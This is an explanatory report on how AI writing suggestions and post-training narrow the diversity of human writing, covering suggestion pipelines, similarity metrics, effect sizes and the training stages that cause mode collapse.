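# How the design of AI writing suggestions affects the diversity of human writing

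## How a writing suggestion reaches the page and what homogenization means

AI writing suggestions are words, sentences or ideas that software offers to a person who is writing. They range from the next word shown above a phone keyboard to a whole essay from a chatbot. The writer may accept, edit or ignore them. Most now come from language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A very large number of people use the same handful of models. Several experiments have found that people who write with AI suggestions produce texts that are more alike than those of people who write without them. Researchers call this homogenization.

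AI suggestions do not always make people's writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays grew more alike when people wrote with one model but not measurably so with another, although the writers relied on both about equally. So how a tool is designed seems to matter, as well as whether people use one.

### The tools

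The smallest suggestions come from predictive keyboards on phones. A strip above the keys shows ways to finish the word someone is typing and, once they have entered it, guesses at the next word. Google's keyboard, Gboard, had more than a billion installs by 2018, according to *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), a paper on how such keyboards learn new words.

Smart replies are short, complete answers to messages, sent with a click. Google's original Smart Reply picked them from a fairly small list that people had vetted. Its successor in Gmail, Suggested Replies, writes a reply based on the conversation and is meant to match the user's tone, as Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes.

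Inline phrase completion shows the rest of a phrase ahead of the cursor as the user types, and a keystroke accepts it. The best-documented example is Gmail's Smart Compose, which its engineers described in *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee et al., 2019). At that time, it was saving users over a billion characters of typing a week.

Other tools show several options at once. The options can be alternative next sentences, as in the research editor CoAuthor, where the tab key opens a menu of five continuations. They can also be ideas, such as story premises, which the writer reads before drafting.

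Chat assistants do the most, taking an instruction in ordinary language and returning a draft or a rewrite. One such assistant, Help Me Write, is built into Gmail. On November 10, 2026, Google began extending a non-personalized version to all adult users of its work and school accounts, switched on by default (Google, 2026). Writing accounts for 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages, and about two-thirds of those writing messages concern text that already exists rather than drafting from nothing, according to a Harvard summary of the study *How People Use ChatGPT*.

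People also use the same assistant in very different ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 55 people to write an essay and let them choose how to use a chatbot. Some asked it for ideas or for comments on their draft. Others wrote an opening paragraph and had the chatbot finish the essay, or asked it to write the whole essay. Twelve refused to let it generate their essay at all.

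### From model to page

Most of these tools go through much the same steps, even when their interfaces differ. Smart Compose is a good example because Chen and colleagues published so much detail about it, though newer tools run on far larger models.

Say someone is answering an email that reads "Do you want tea?" and has typed the letter Y. The program first gathers context: the text so far, the subject line, the earlier message, the date and time, and the writer's locale (so a British user gets "behaviour" and an American gets "behavior"). It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary, here 50,000 English words, a probability of coming next.

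Decoding is the procedure that turns a table of probabilities into text. Smart Compose uses beam search, which keeps a small set of candidate phrases, extends each with its most likely next words and discards all but the best results. It repeats these steps until the candidates reach the end of a sentence or a length limit. Many other tools draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce different text the second time. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Beam search involves no randomness, so two people with the same model and the same context get the same phrase.

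The next step, ranking, orders and filters the candidates, which determines what the writer sees. Smart Compose can drop offensive words at this point. Its engineers also removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun, after the model followed a sentence about meeting an investor with "him" and one about meeting a nurse with "her". The program scores the remaining candidates by the probability the model assigns them, adjusted for length. It shows the writer only the top candidate, "es please" in the tea example, and only if its score exceeds a threshold.

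*Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) explains that phone keyboards score each candidate word on how well it matches where the finger landed and how well it fits the sentence. If the best candidate scores far enough above the literal typing, the keyboard autocorrects to that candidate. Words outside the keyboard's vocabulary can never appear in the suggestion strip, and the keyboard may "correct" them even when the user has typed them properly. Anyone who texts in a dialect has probably had this happen.

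Interfaces then differ considerably in when and how they show the suggestion to the writer. Smart Compose aims to respond at nearly every keystroke, within 60 milliseconds 90% of the time. The experimental editor in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) waited until the writer had paused for 750 milliseconds. About 1.5 seconds into the pause, text began to appear letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing it, and the writer could press the tab key to accept it one word at a time.

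Last, the writer decides whether to use the suggestion. The acceptance rate is the share of offered suggestions that writers insert into their text. In Padmakumar and He's experiment it was about 70%, and the model wrote roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays. The researchers told participants to request suggestions at least five times per essay, so writers without that instruction might have used fewer. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports, from Google's internal data, that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write took its suggestion. This figure is a share of users rather than suggestions, so it could include someone who accepted one draft and rejected twenty.

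Variety can be lost at any of these steps, and later steps don't easily restore it. In *Technohybridism*, a philosophical paper on how machine-made phrasing enters common use, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish the range of formulations that models propose from what people select, how often they take it up and how long it stays in circulation. On their account, text that nobody takes up has no effect, however much of it the models generate. People also cannot choose, through the tool, a phrase that the model never proposed. When many people draw on the same few models, their choices are correlated from the start, unlike phrases they invent independently. This argument is structural rather than empirical, but it explains why a small loss of range in a model could show up across thousands of texts.

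### What homogenization means

Homogenization means that texts by different writers on the same task become more similar to one another than they would be without the tool. Five people who describe the same bus timetable will write similar things anyway, so an experiment needs a comparison group that writes unaided. Collective diversity is how much the texts of a group differ from one another. Padmakumar and He estimated homogenization by averaging the similarity between each essay and the others on its topic, and diversity by counting how many of the phrases and key points in the whole collection were unique.

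Both are facts about a group, so neither can be seen in a single text. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), a study of people working with one or several assistants, notes that AI help may improve individual essays while their claims, themes, examples or phrasing become more similar across people. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also treats diversity as both a property of single works and a collective consequence of widespread AI use.

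In an invented example, five people answer the question "Does money lead to happiness?" A nurse says yes, because a raise let her give up night shifts. A student also says yes, because he can't enjoy anything while he owes rent. A bookkeeper says no, because her richest clients are the ones who phone at midnight. A retired bus driver also says no and tells the story of his brother's inheritance. A farmer says it depends on the harvest.

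Now suppose the same five people had written with an AI assistant. All five essays would have correct spelling and paragraphs that follow from one another, and a teacher would give each a higher mark. But the nurse, the student and the bookkeeper would all argue that money matters until it covers basic needs, and that relationships matter more after that. A teacher who read only the nurse's essay would see just the improvement, and would have to read all five to notice that the night shifts, the rent and the midnight phone calls were gone.

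Texts can converge in vocabulary, argument or stance, and one can happen without the others. If all three writers had used "financial security" instead of their own words but kept their own points, only their vocabulary would have converged. Texts converge in argument when they give the same reasons and examples, even if the words differ. Stance is the side or attitude a text takes on the question. Before using the assistant, the nurse and the student shared a stance, but their arguments had nothing in common. With the assistant, those two moved from "yes", and the bookkeeper from "no", to the same "up to a point", so all three converged in stance as well as in argument. Liapis and Panagopoulos, who use a similar series of levels, observe that changes further from the surface matter more and are harder to get evidence for. A program can count words fairly easily, but a person or another model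 has to judge what an essay is arguing.

Abdulhai and colleagues used this question about money in an experiment and found shifts at all three levels. Of the 100 participants, 45 wrote without AI. Among the 55 with a chatbot, 27 had it generate much of their text, while 28 used it lightly or not at all. Compared with the unaided essays, the heavy users' essays had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, appealed more often to statistics and expert opinion, and were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral on the question. On a map that placed essays with similar meanings close together, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the rest, while the essays of the other 28 lay among the unaided ones. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without AI.

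The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view about money may have been the most willing to let the chatbot write the essay, in which case some of the neutrality was their own. A language model also classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The result fits convergence in stance well, but comparing heavy users with everyone else can't show how much of that convergence the chatbot caused.

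Homogenization is similarity between texts, while monotony is repetition within one text. An essay that repeats the same four adjectives is dull, but it still adds to the variety of the group if nobody else writes that way. The five improved essays might each have a rich vocabulary and still be homogenized because they all use the same words.

A menu of suggestions that all resemble each other is a separate problem. If the bookkeeper opens a list and finds five rewordings of one sentence, she has little real choice, but the farmer's list may be entirely different, so their essays need not converge. Five truly different options can still produce matching essays if everyone sees the same five and most people take the first. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of what researchers mean by diversity in model output, separates variety within one response from variety across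 responses. It reports that current models tend to give a single answer that covers several viewpoints, at the expense of giving different answers when asked again. This is roughly what happened to the invented essays, which all became more balanced, three of them in the same way.

### Why people care, and where uniformity is welcome

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that AI help can mask the small signs of region, culture and personality that help a reader recognize the writer. They argue that the resulting drift in style is not neutral, because the training text overrepresents English-speaking and wealthier populations. Consistent with this, an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos, found that AI suggestions moved the writing of Indian participants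 toward Western styles.

Another worry is that groups will have fewer ideas to discuss. Work on group problem-solving suggests that a varied group can outperform a group of individually abler people who all think alike. If everyone's first draft contains the same three arguments, the group loses some of that variety, even if each draft reads well.

Writing suggestions may also create a feedback loop, because future models will learn from text that people wrote with the help of current ones. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that by late 2024 AI had assisted with about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Research on training models on model-generated text has found that the rarest material disappears first, although later work found that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text. People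 also pick up phrases from what they read, so suggested phrases can spread without any retraining.

Uniformity is sometimes harmless or even useful. A notice about what to do when a gas alarm sounds doesn't need to be original. Dhingra argues that variation is mostly error in matters of fact and safety, but that people want it in creative work and in the representation of different groups. Much everyday correspondence doesn't need variety either. Smart Compose is meant to reduce repetitive typing, and little is lost when it suggests "You're welcome" in reply to "Thank you!" Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that AI help can make formal or high-stakes messages quicker to write and warmer in tone. Some texts need both uniformity and variety. Dhingra's example is the answer to a question about managing severe chronic pain, which should give everyone the same facts about dosages and drug interactions,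 and also a wide range of treatments to consider.

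## How similarity between writers is measured and how large the effect is

There is no single score for how alike a group of texts is. Researchers compare wording, count repeated ideas, or turn each text into numbers and measure the distances, and these methods can disagree. Three invented sentences about whether money leads to happiness show why:

- A: "Money buys time with family."
- B: "Money costs time with family."
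- C: "Wealth frees hours for relatives."

A and B differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while A and C share no words but mean much the same thing.

### Four ways to score a group of texts

The most common measure is average pairwise similarity. The researcher compares a text, d, with each of the n − 1 other texts on its topic and takes the average:

hom(d) = [sim(d, d₁) + sim(d, d₂) + … + sim(d, dₙ₋₁)] ÷ (n − 1)

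The homogenization of the group is the average of these scores over all the texts. "Sim" can be any score of how similar two texts are. Padmakumar and He mainly used Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For two sentences of equal length, Rouge-L is the number of words in that sequence divided by the number of words in each sentence.

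A and B are the two sentences that disagree, but they share four words out of five ("money", "time", "with" and "family"), so Rouge-L gives the pair a score of 0.8. C has no words in common with either, so both of its pairs score 0. That makes hom 0.4 for A and B and 0 for C, and the group average is about 0.27.

Another measure is the share of unique n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams in the whole collection divided by the total number. The three sentences contain fifteen words, eleven of them different, which gives 0.73. They contain twelve two-word runs, ten of them different, which gives 0.83. A lower score means more repetition, but not necessarily between writers. One person who uses a phrase five times lowers the score as much as five people who use it once each. The score also falls as a collection grows, because people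 reuse common words, so only collections of about the same size can be compared fairly.

To measure ideas more directly, Padmakumar and He had a language model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They then used a program to group points that were more similar than a chosen cutoff, and divided the number of groups by the number of points to get a score. If the three sentences A, B and C each make one point, a program using Rouge-L merges A and B, which leaves two groups and a score of 0.67. A human reader would merge A and C and get the same score, so the right score can come from the wrong grouping. The score also depends heavily on the cutoff. Essays written without AI scored 0.98 with a strict cutoff and 0.54 with a loose one, so a score is useful mainly for comparison with others that use the same cutoff.

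The last of the four measures uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, compared each short story in their experiment with the average of the others in its group:

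score(d) = cosine(embedding of d, average embedding of the other texts)

Suppose an encoder gives A the numbers (0.8, 0.6), B (1, 0) and C (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The cosine is 0.96 for A and C, 0.8 for A and B, and 0.6 for B and C, so the two sentences that agree are now the closest pair. A's average pairwise cosine with B and C is 0.88. The average of B and C is (0.8, 0.4), and A's cosine with that average is higher, at 0.98, because averaging B and C cancels out some of the difference between them. Scores against a group average therefore tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Neither kind of average can distinguish a group of moderately similar texts from a group split into two sets of very similar texts that differ from each other.

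No single score is enough, so *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares many and recommends three that overlap little. One is how much a file-compression program can shrink the collection, since repetitive text compresses better. The others are how often long n-grams recur and how much each text's wording overlaps with the rest. But all three measure wording, so they would have the same problem with A and C as Rouge-L.

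### Why pairs are not independent evidence

A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, and each essay is in 99 of them, so the similarity scores are not independent. If one writer's essay is very unlike the rest, 99 scores drop at once. A significance test that assumes independent observations would treat these as 99 separate pieces of evidence, and its p-value would be far too small.

Giving each essay a single score, as hom does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The goat poem lowers its own score and everyone else's, so the group average can vary up to twice as much as the spread of the individual scores suggests. Padmakumar and He used ordinary t-tests on scores of this kind, so their p-values are probably too small.

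One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person's influence on every pair they belong to. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood*, a brain-imaging study, used one because each of its 67 participants appeared in 66 pairs. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, applied the same idea to text. They asked 125 people to define various concepts and modelled the distance between each two definitions roughly like this:

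distance between i and j = group average + effect of i + effect of j + remainder

Person i's effect is how far that person's definitions tend to be from everyone else's. The group average is the expected distance between the definitions of two people picked at random. A researcher studying writing tools can add a term for whether the pair wrote with AI. The model then evaluates that term relative to the variation between people, who are far fewer than the pairs.

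A permutation test can account for the dependence between pairs that share an essay without using a model. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* pooled the essays from two conditions, shuffled the condition labels among them and recalculated the difference in similarity, 1,000 times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If 12 of the 1,000 do, it is 0.012. The test accounts for the dependence because an unusual essay affects all its pairs in every shuffle. Padmakumar and He used this kind of test for their shares of unique key points, which makes those results more reliable than the ones from the t-tests.

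### The effect of text length

Embedding similarity also depends on text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) uses one of Liu's earlier results to show how badly this can mislead. Liu had analyzed comments from two political forums on Reddit and found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, conservatives' comments had become more alike relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments had changed much less.

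The encoder in that study, DeBERTa-v3, had not been trained to judge whether two texts are similar. It gives almost all texts embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, so two random comments had a cosine of 0.92. Longer comments lie even closer to that shared direction. To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut them to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. The average pairwise cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This increase is eight times the shift that Liu had reported, even though the comments and the people who wrote them stayed the same.

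Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. This measure made the shrinking look like growing diversity and its end look like a turn toward uniformity. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any forum and any year. The replacements preserved only the comments' approximate lengths, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps.

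They correct for length by sorting the comments into five bands by word count, calculating the average pairwise cosine within each band, and averaging the five results. With DeBERTa, this reduced the difference between the groups from 3.96 standard deviations (p = 0.02) to 1.09 (p = 0.26), which is too small to distinguish from chance. Using an encoder trained to judge similarity can also help, but not reliably. Of two such encoders, one gave similarity scores that barely changed with length, while the other's scores rose from 0.45 to 0.61 as the comments grew from 10 words to 150.

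Another common fix is to subtract the average embedding from every text's embedding and rescale the result. When Liu and Shu did this with Doshi and Hauser's stories, the effect reversed, and the AI-assisted stories looked less alike than the unaided ones. The AI-assisted stories' embeddings had been close to the average, so the subtraction left only small differences, which the rescaling magnified.

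Liu and Shu rated 31 studies on their exposure to this error. Six of the 12 that compared different periods were at risk, as were four of the other 19. Studies at risk meet the conditions for the error, but their results may still be right. Randomized experiments are safer, but AI help can lengthen texts there too. Doshi and Hauser's AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer than the unaided ones. With length held constant, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike by 0.21 standard deviations when similarity was measured with DeBERTa, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the essays that were more alike were slightly shorter than the unaided ones (368 words against 376), so length is an unlikely explanation.

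### Shared wording and shared ideas

Even if a study gets all this right and finds that texts have grown more alike, people may be using the same phrases to express different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) argues that researchers often treat similar wording as evidence of similar thinking. It tests the distinction on computer code, where wording and thinking are easier to separate.

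Burtch used two scores to measure similarity among 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. One score compares the literal text of the code, giving more weight to rare terms. The other uses an encoder built to find code that does a similar job. To check the scores, Burtch compared programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. As expected, programs with the same naming style were more similar on the text score, and programs with the same method were more similar on the encoder score.

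After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between the texts of two entries in the same contest fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. This adds up to about 0.07 by mid-2026, from a starting level of about 0.78. Distance in approach showed no significant change. Burtch also calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a contest's entries vary:

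effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the variation that lies along direction k. The rank would be 1 if all the variation lay along one direction, and 10 if it were spread evenly over ten. The rank for text fell by 0.16 a month relative to trend, from about 33, while the rank for approach did not fall.

Convergence was strongest in incidental details. Many programs set a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 92% of the entries that set one used 42, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Variable names and data-loading code also converged, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch attributes this difference to people telling the assistant which method they want and leaving the rest to it.

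I would trust the effective rank more than the distances here.

The confidence interval for distance in approach is wide enough to include a fall as fast as the one in text, so that result doesn't rule out convergence. The interval for the rank excludes a fall of that size. People may also have thought more alike in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written. A ten-point rise in the AI share went with a drop of 0.017 in textual distance and a smaller but still significant drop of 0.009 in distance in approach. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed, which most writing does not.

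*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, found nearly the opposite pattern in prose. It compared college application essays written before and after ChatGPT's release, by 372,793 people in total. The later essays had more varied words but less varied ideas, both within each essay and between applicants. Changes in essay length can distort comparisons over time, and Liu and Shu list a 2025 study of admissions essays by Moon and colleagues among the studies this may affect. But Moon, Kushlev and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, whose results suggest that AI use is a cause.

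Burtch's account of delegation could explain both results. A contestant who picks the algorithm keeps control of the main idea, while an applicant who asks a chatbot for a moving personal statement may let it choose the theme too. This is a conjecture, but Padmakumar and He's results fit it. The model supplied around 40% of the key points in a typical co-written essay, and with one of their two models, both the wording and the key points became more similar. The key points were also more similar on an embedding-based score, so shared words alone don't explain the result.

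Writers' wording doesn't always become more similar. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers from 44 years of a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years, on measures that account for text length. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but this increase had disappeared by 2026.

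### How large the effect is

Percentages can make the effect sound bigger than it is. Doshi and Hauser found that access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.871 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores of the unaided stories spanned 8.10 points, so the increase was 10.7% of that range, not a 10.7% increase in similarity. The range depends on just the two most extreme stories. If one unusual story had widened it to 16.2 points, the same effect would have been 5.4% of the range.

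The standard deviation, which reflects how far scores typically lie from their average, is a steadier unit for measuring the effect. Liu and Shu put the same published result at 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story by someone with access to one AI idea scored higher on similarity than about 71% of the unaided stories. The effect is noticeable, but the two sets of scores overlap a great deal.

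The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis by De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, which combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people doing creative work with and without AI. It used a three-level model to account for effect sizes that came from the same study. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives a pooled effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unaided one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not explain it.

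The pooled figure averages results from very different measures, though. From Doshi and Hauser's stories alone, Liu and Shu got effects ranging from 0.29 to 1.03 standard deviations, depending on the encoder and on whether they compared stories with each other or with the group average. The figure also covers creative work in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of autocomplete or any other single design.

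Homogenization was stronger when people generated ideas within constraints than when the task was almost completely open. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the meta-analysis, gives the examples of improving public transportation and listing uses for a paperclip. The researchers treated writing and visual art as separate categories and found no strong evidence that homogenization in either differed from that in the open-ended tasks.

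Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, but a few studies compared essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. According to Dolan, these also showed a small but significant loss of diversity, though the researchers call this part of their findings tentative. Liu and Shu found that the risk from changes in text length is greatest when comparing periods, so the laboratory results are firmer for now.

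## How training narrows what a model suggests

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. It learns from a huge number of writers who disagree with each other, and its predictions keep much of that disagreement. But a base model is awkward to use as an assistant, since it may respond to a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This produces a feedback-tuned model, the kind used in nearly all current assistants.

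Preference tuning gives each answer a score, called a reward, and raises the average reward of the model's output. The surest way to do this is to give the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and doesn't remove it. With the penalty, the best achievable probabilities have a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

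new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ τ) ÷ Z

Here τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model has four ways to open an essay on money and happiness, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. All four are equally good, but annotators like the first a little better because it sounds familiar, so its reward is one point higher. If τ is 0.5, the first opening's weight is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the new probabilities are 83%, 8%, 6% and 3%. The chance that two writers get the same opening rises from 30% to 70%. All four openings are still possible, but temperature and other decoding settings now act on these lopsided probabilities.

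Annotators do seem to prefer the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that people favor answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would therefore still push the model toward conventional answers, and collecting more ratings would not help. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), other researchers traced the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data rather than to the text that base models learn from.

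### The experiment with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

In 2023, Padmakumar and He tested whether this narrowing carries over into what people write. They hired 38 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting. The ten topics came from a New York Times series for students, such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model), and one with InstructGPT (a feedback-tuned model), in random order. The study produced ten essays per topic in each condition, or 300 in all.

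The writers worked in the CoAuthor editor, which offered a menu of five continuations. The researchers set the temperature at 0.9 and penalized repeated words so that decoding itself would reduce variety as little as possible.

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | – | 71% | 70% |
| Share of characters from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity within a list of five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |
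| Similarity of key points between writers | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Unique five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT made essays significantly more alike, and heavier use can't explain the difference. Its five suggestions were also more similar to each other than GPT-3's were.

The repeated phrases suggest that InstructGPT made essays on the same topic more alike by restating the essay question, which was the same for everyone writing on that topic. In the unaided essays, many of the most common five-word phrases were filler, such as "in my opinion the most". In the essays written with InstructGPT, most came from the question, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which appeared 11 times.

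Padmakumar and He checked whether the convergence came from the model's text or from people changing how they wrote. The editor logged every keystroke, so they knew whether the person or the model had produced each character. They matched each key point to the sentence that shared the most wording with it, and credited the point to the model if it had supplied more than half of that sentence. The phrases people typed themselves were about as repetitive in all three conditions. The key points credited to people were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, but the points credited to InstructGPT were more alike than those credited to GPT-3. So the loss of variety came mainly from text InstructGPT contributed.

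This is good news if it holds, because people kept their own range when they typed for themselves. But the researchers could compare key points only between the two AI conditions, so they would not have detected a shift in people's own arguments if both assistants had caused it by the same amount. Each essay was also a single interaction, and months of use could have a different effect.

The differences are also small. InstructGPT raised the similarity of key points by 0.0124, or about 8%. The score with GPT-3 was higher by only a third as much, so GPT-3 may have had an effect too small to detect in 100 essays. Both models are long out of date, and they may have differed in more than their feedback tuning. Studies that follow one model through its training are a better test of the cause.

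### Which stage of training removes the variety

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had each copy answer every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks ranging from news summaries to short stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A version called Think, which learned from the outputs of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference tuning. Instruct, which learned from a broader mix, lost 38% and then 23%. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original variety.

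Fine-tuning the already narrowed Think model to produce Instruct typically recovered 40% of the lost variety. The researchers attribute this to the broader examples, although retraining a narrowed model could itself affect variety.

Other work attributes more of the narrowing to preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that variety fell at both stages when they had models review 742 books. Reviews were almost uniformly positive for 2.8% of the books when humans wrote them, 5.9% when the base model Llama-2 did, 44.7% with a version fine-tuned on examples, and 82.1% with one tuned on human feedback. With GPT-4 and a plain request, the share was 100%. Someone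 who hated a novel and asks for a draft review will probably get a positive one and have to push for changes.

These results are compatible if the amount of diversity lost at each training stage depends on the data. Fine-tuning on two models' outputs would leave little diversity for preference tuning to remove, while fine-tuning on varied examples would leave more. The label "feedback-tuned" would then be only a rough guide to how narrow a model's output is.

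Larger models don't solve the problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models from two families write stories that began "Once upon a time". Larger base models varied characters, places and genres more than smaller ones did. After tuning, the trend reversed, and the largest models varied them least. The likely reason is that larger models fit the tuning examples more closely, including their narrow range.

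Some of the variety that tuning removes from a base model's answers consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, the decline in variety was 38% as large as among all answers for one set of programming problems, and 83% as large for instructions with checkable rules, such as a required format. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) even found that tuning increased diversity of meaning when only valid outputs were counted.

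That objection is weaker for Padmakumar and He's experiment. If GPT-3's extra variety had been mostly nonsense, writers would presumably have rejected more of its suggestions, but they didn't. For stories, quality and variety do seem to conflict. A model acting as judge preferred the tuned Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The average distance in meaning between stories was 0.54 for the base model and only 0.20 for Think, even though Think's stories used a wider range of phrasing. Measuring only wording would therefore have suggested that tuning made the stories more diverse.

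### Similar answers from different models

Models from different companies can give similar answers, so people who use different assistants may still get similar suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

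Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that even pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they share ideas. The stricter comparison still showed some convergence, with pairs of answers to the same request scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

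Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most requests would probably produce more varied answers. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and the study has no human answers for comparison. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

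Current models give similar answers to at least some requests, but it is unknown how much narrower their range of answers is than people's. The cause of the similarity is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or models learning from each other's output. They also studied reward models, the programs that score answers during preference tuning, and found that the scores matched human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on these scores could favor one good answer over another that people like about as much.

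### Training that preserves variety

Several groups have changed the training itself. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. Ordinary preference tuning learns from pairs, each with a better-liked story and a less-liked one. Chung and colleagues gave each pair a weight:

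loss for the pair = deviation of the better-liked story × ordinary loss

Deviation is a story's average distance from the other stories for its prompt, rescaled so that the most typical story normally scores 0 and the average score is 1. The model then learns most from good stories that are unlike the rest, and nothing from a pair in which the preferred story is the most typical one.

One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about nervous new monarchs, and the fourth was about a newly promoted manager with imposter syndrome. The much smaller retrained model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child diver whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These stories are far more varied, though judging by the summaries, the ones about the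 couple and the diver have little to do with a king.

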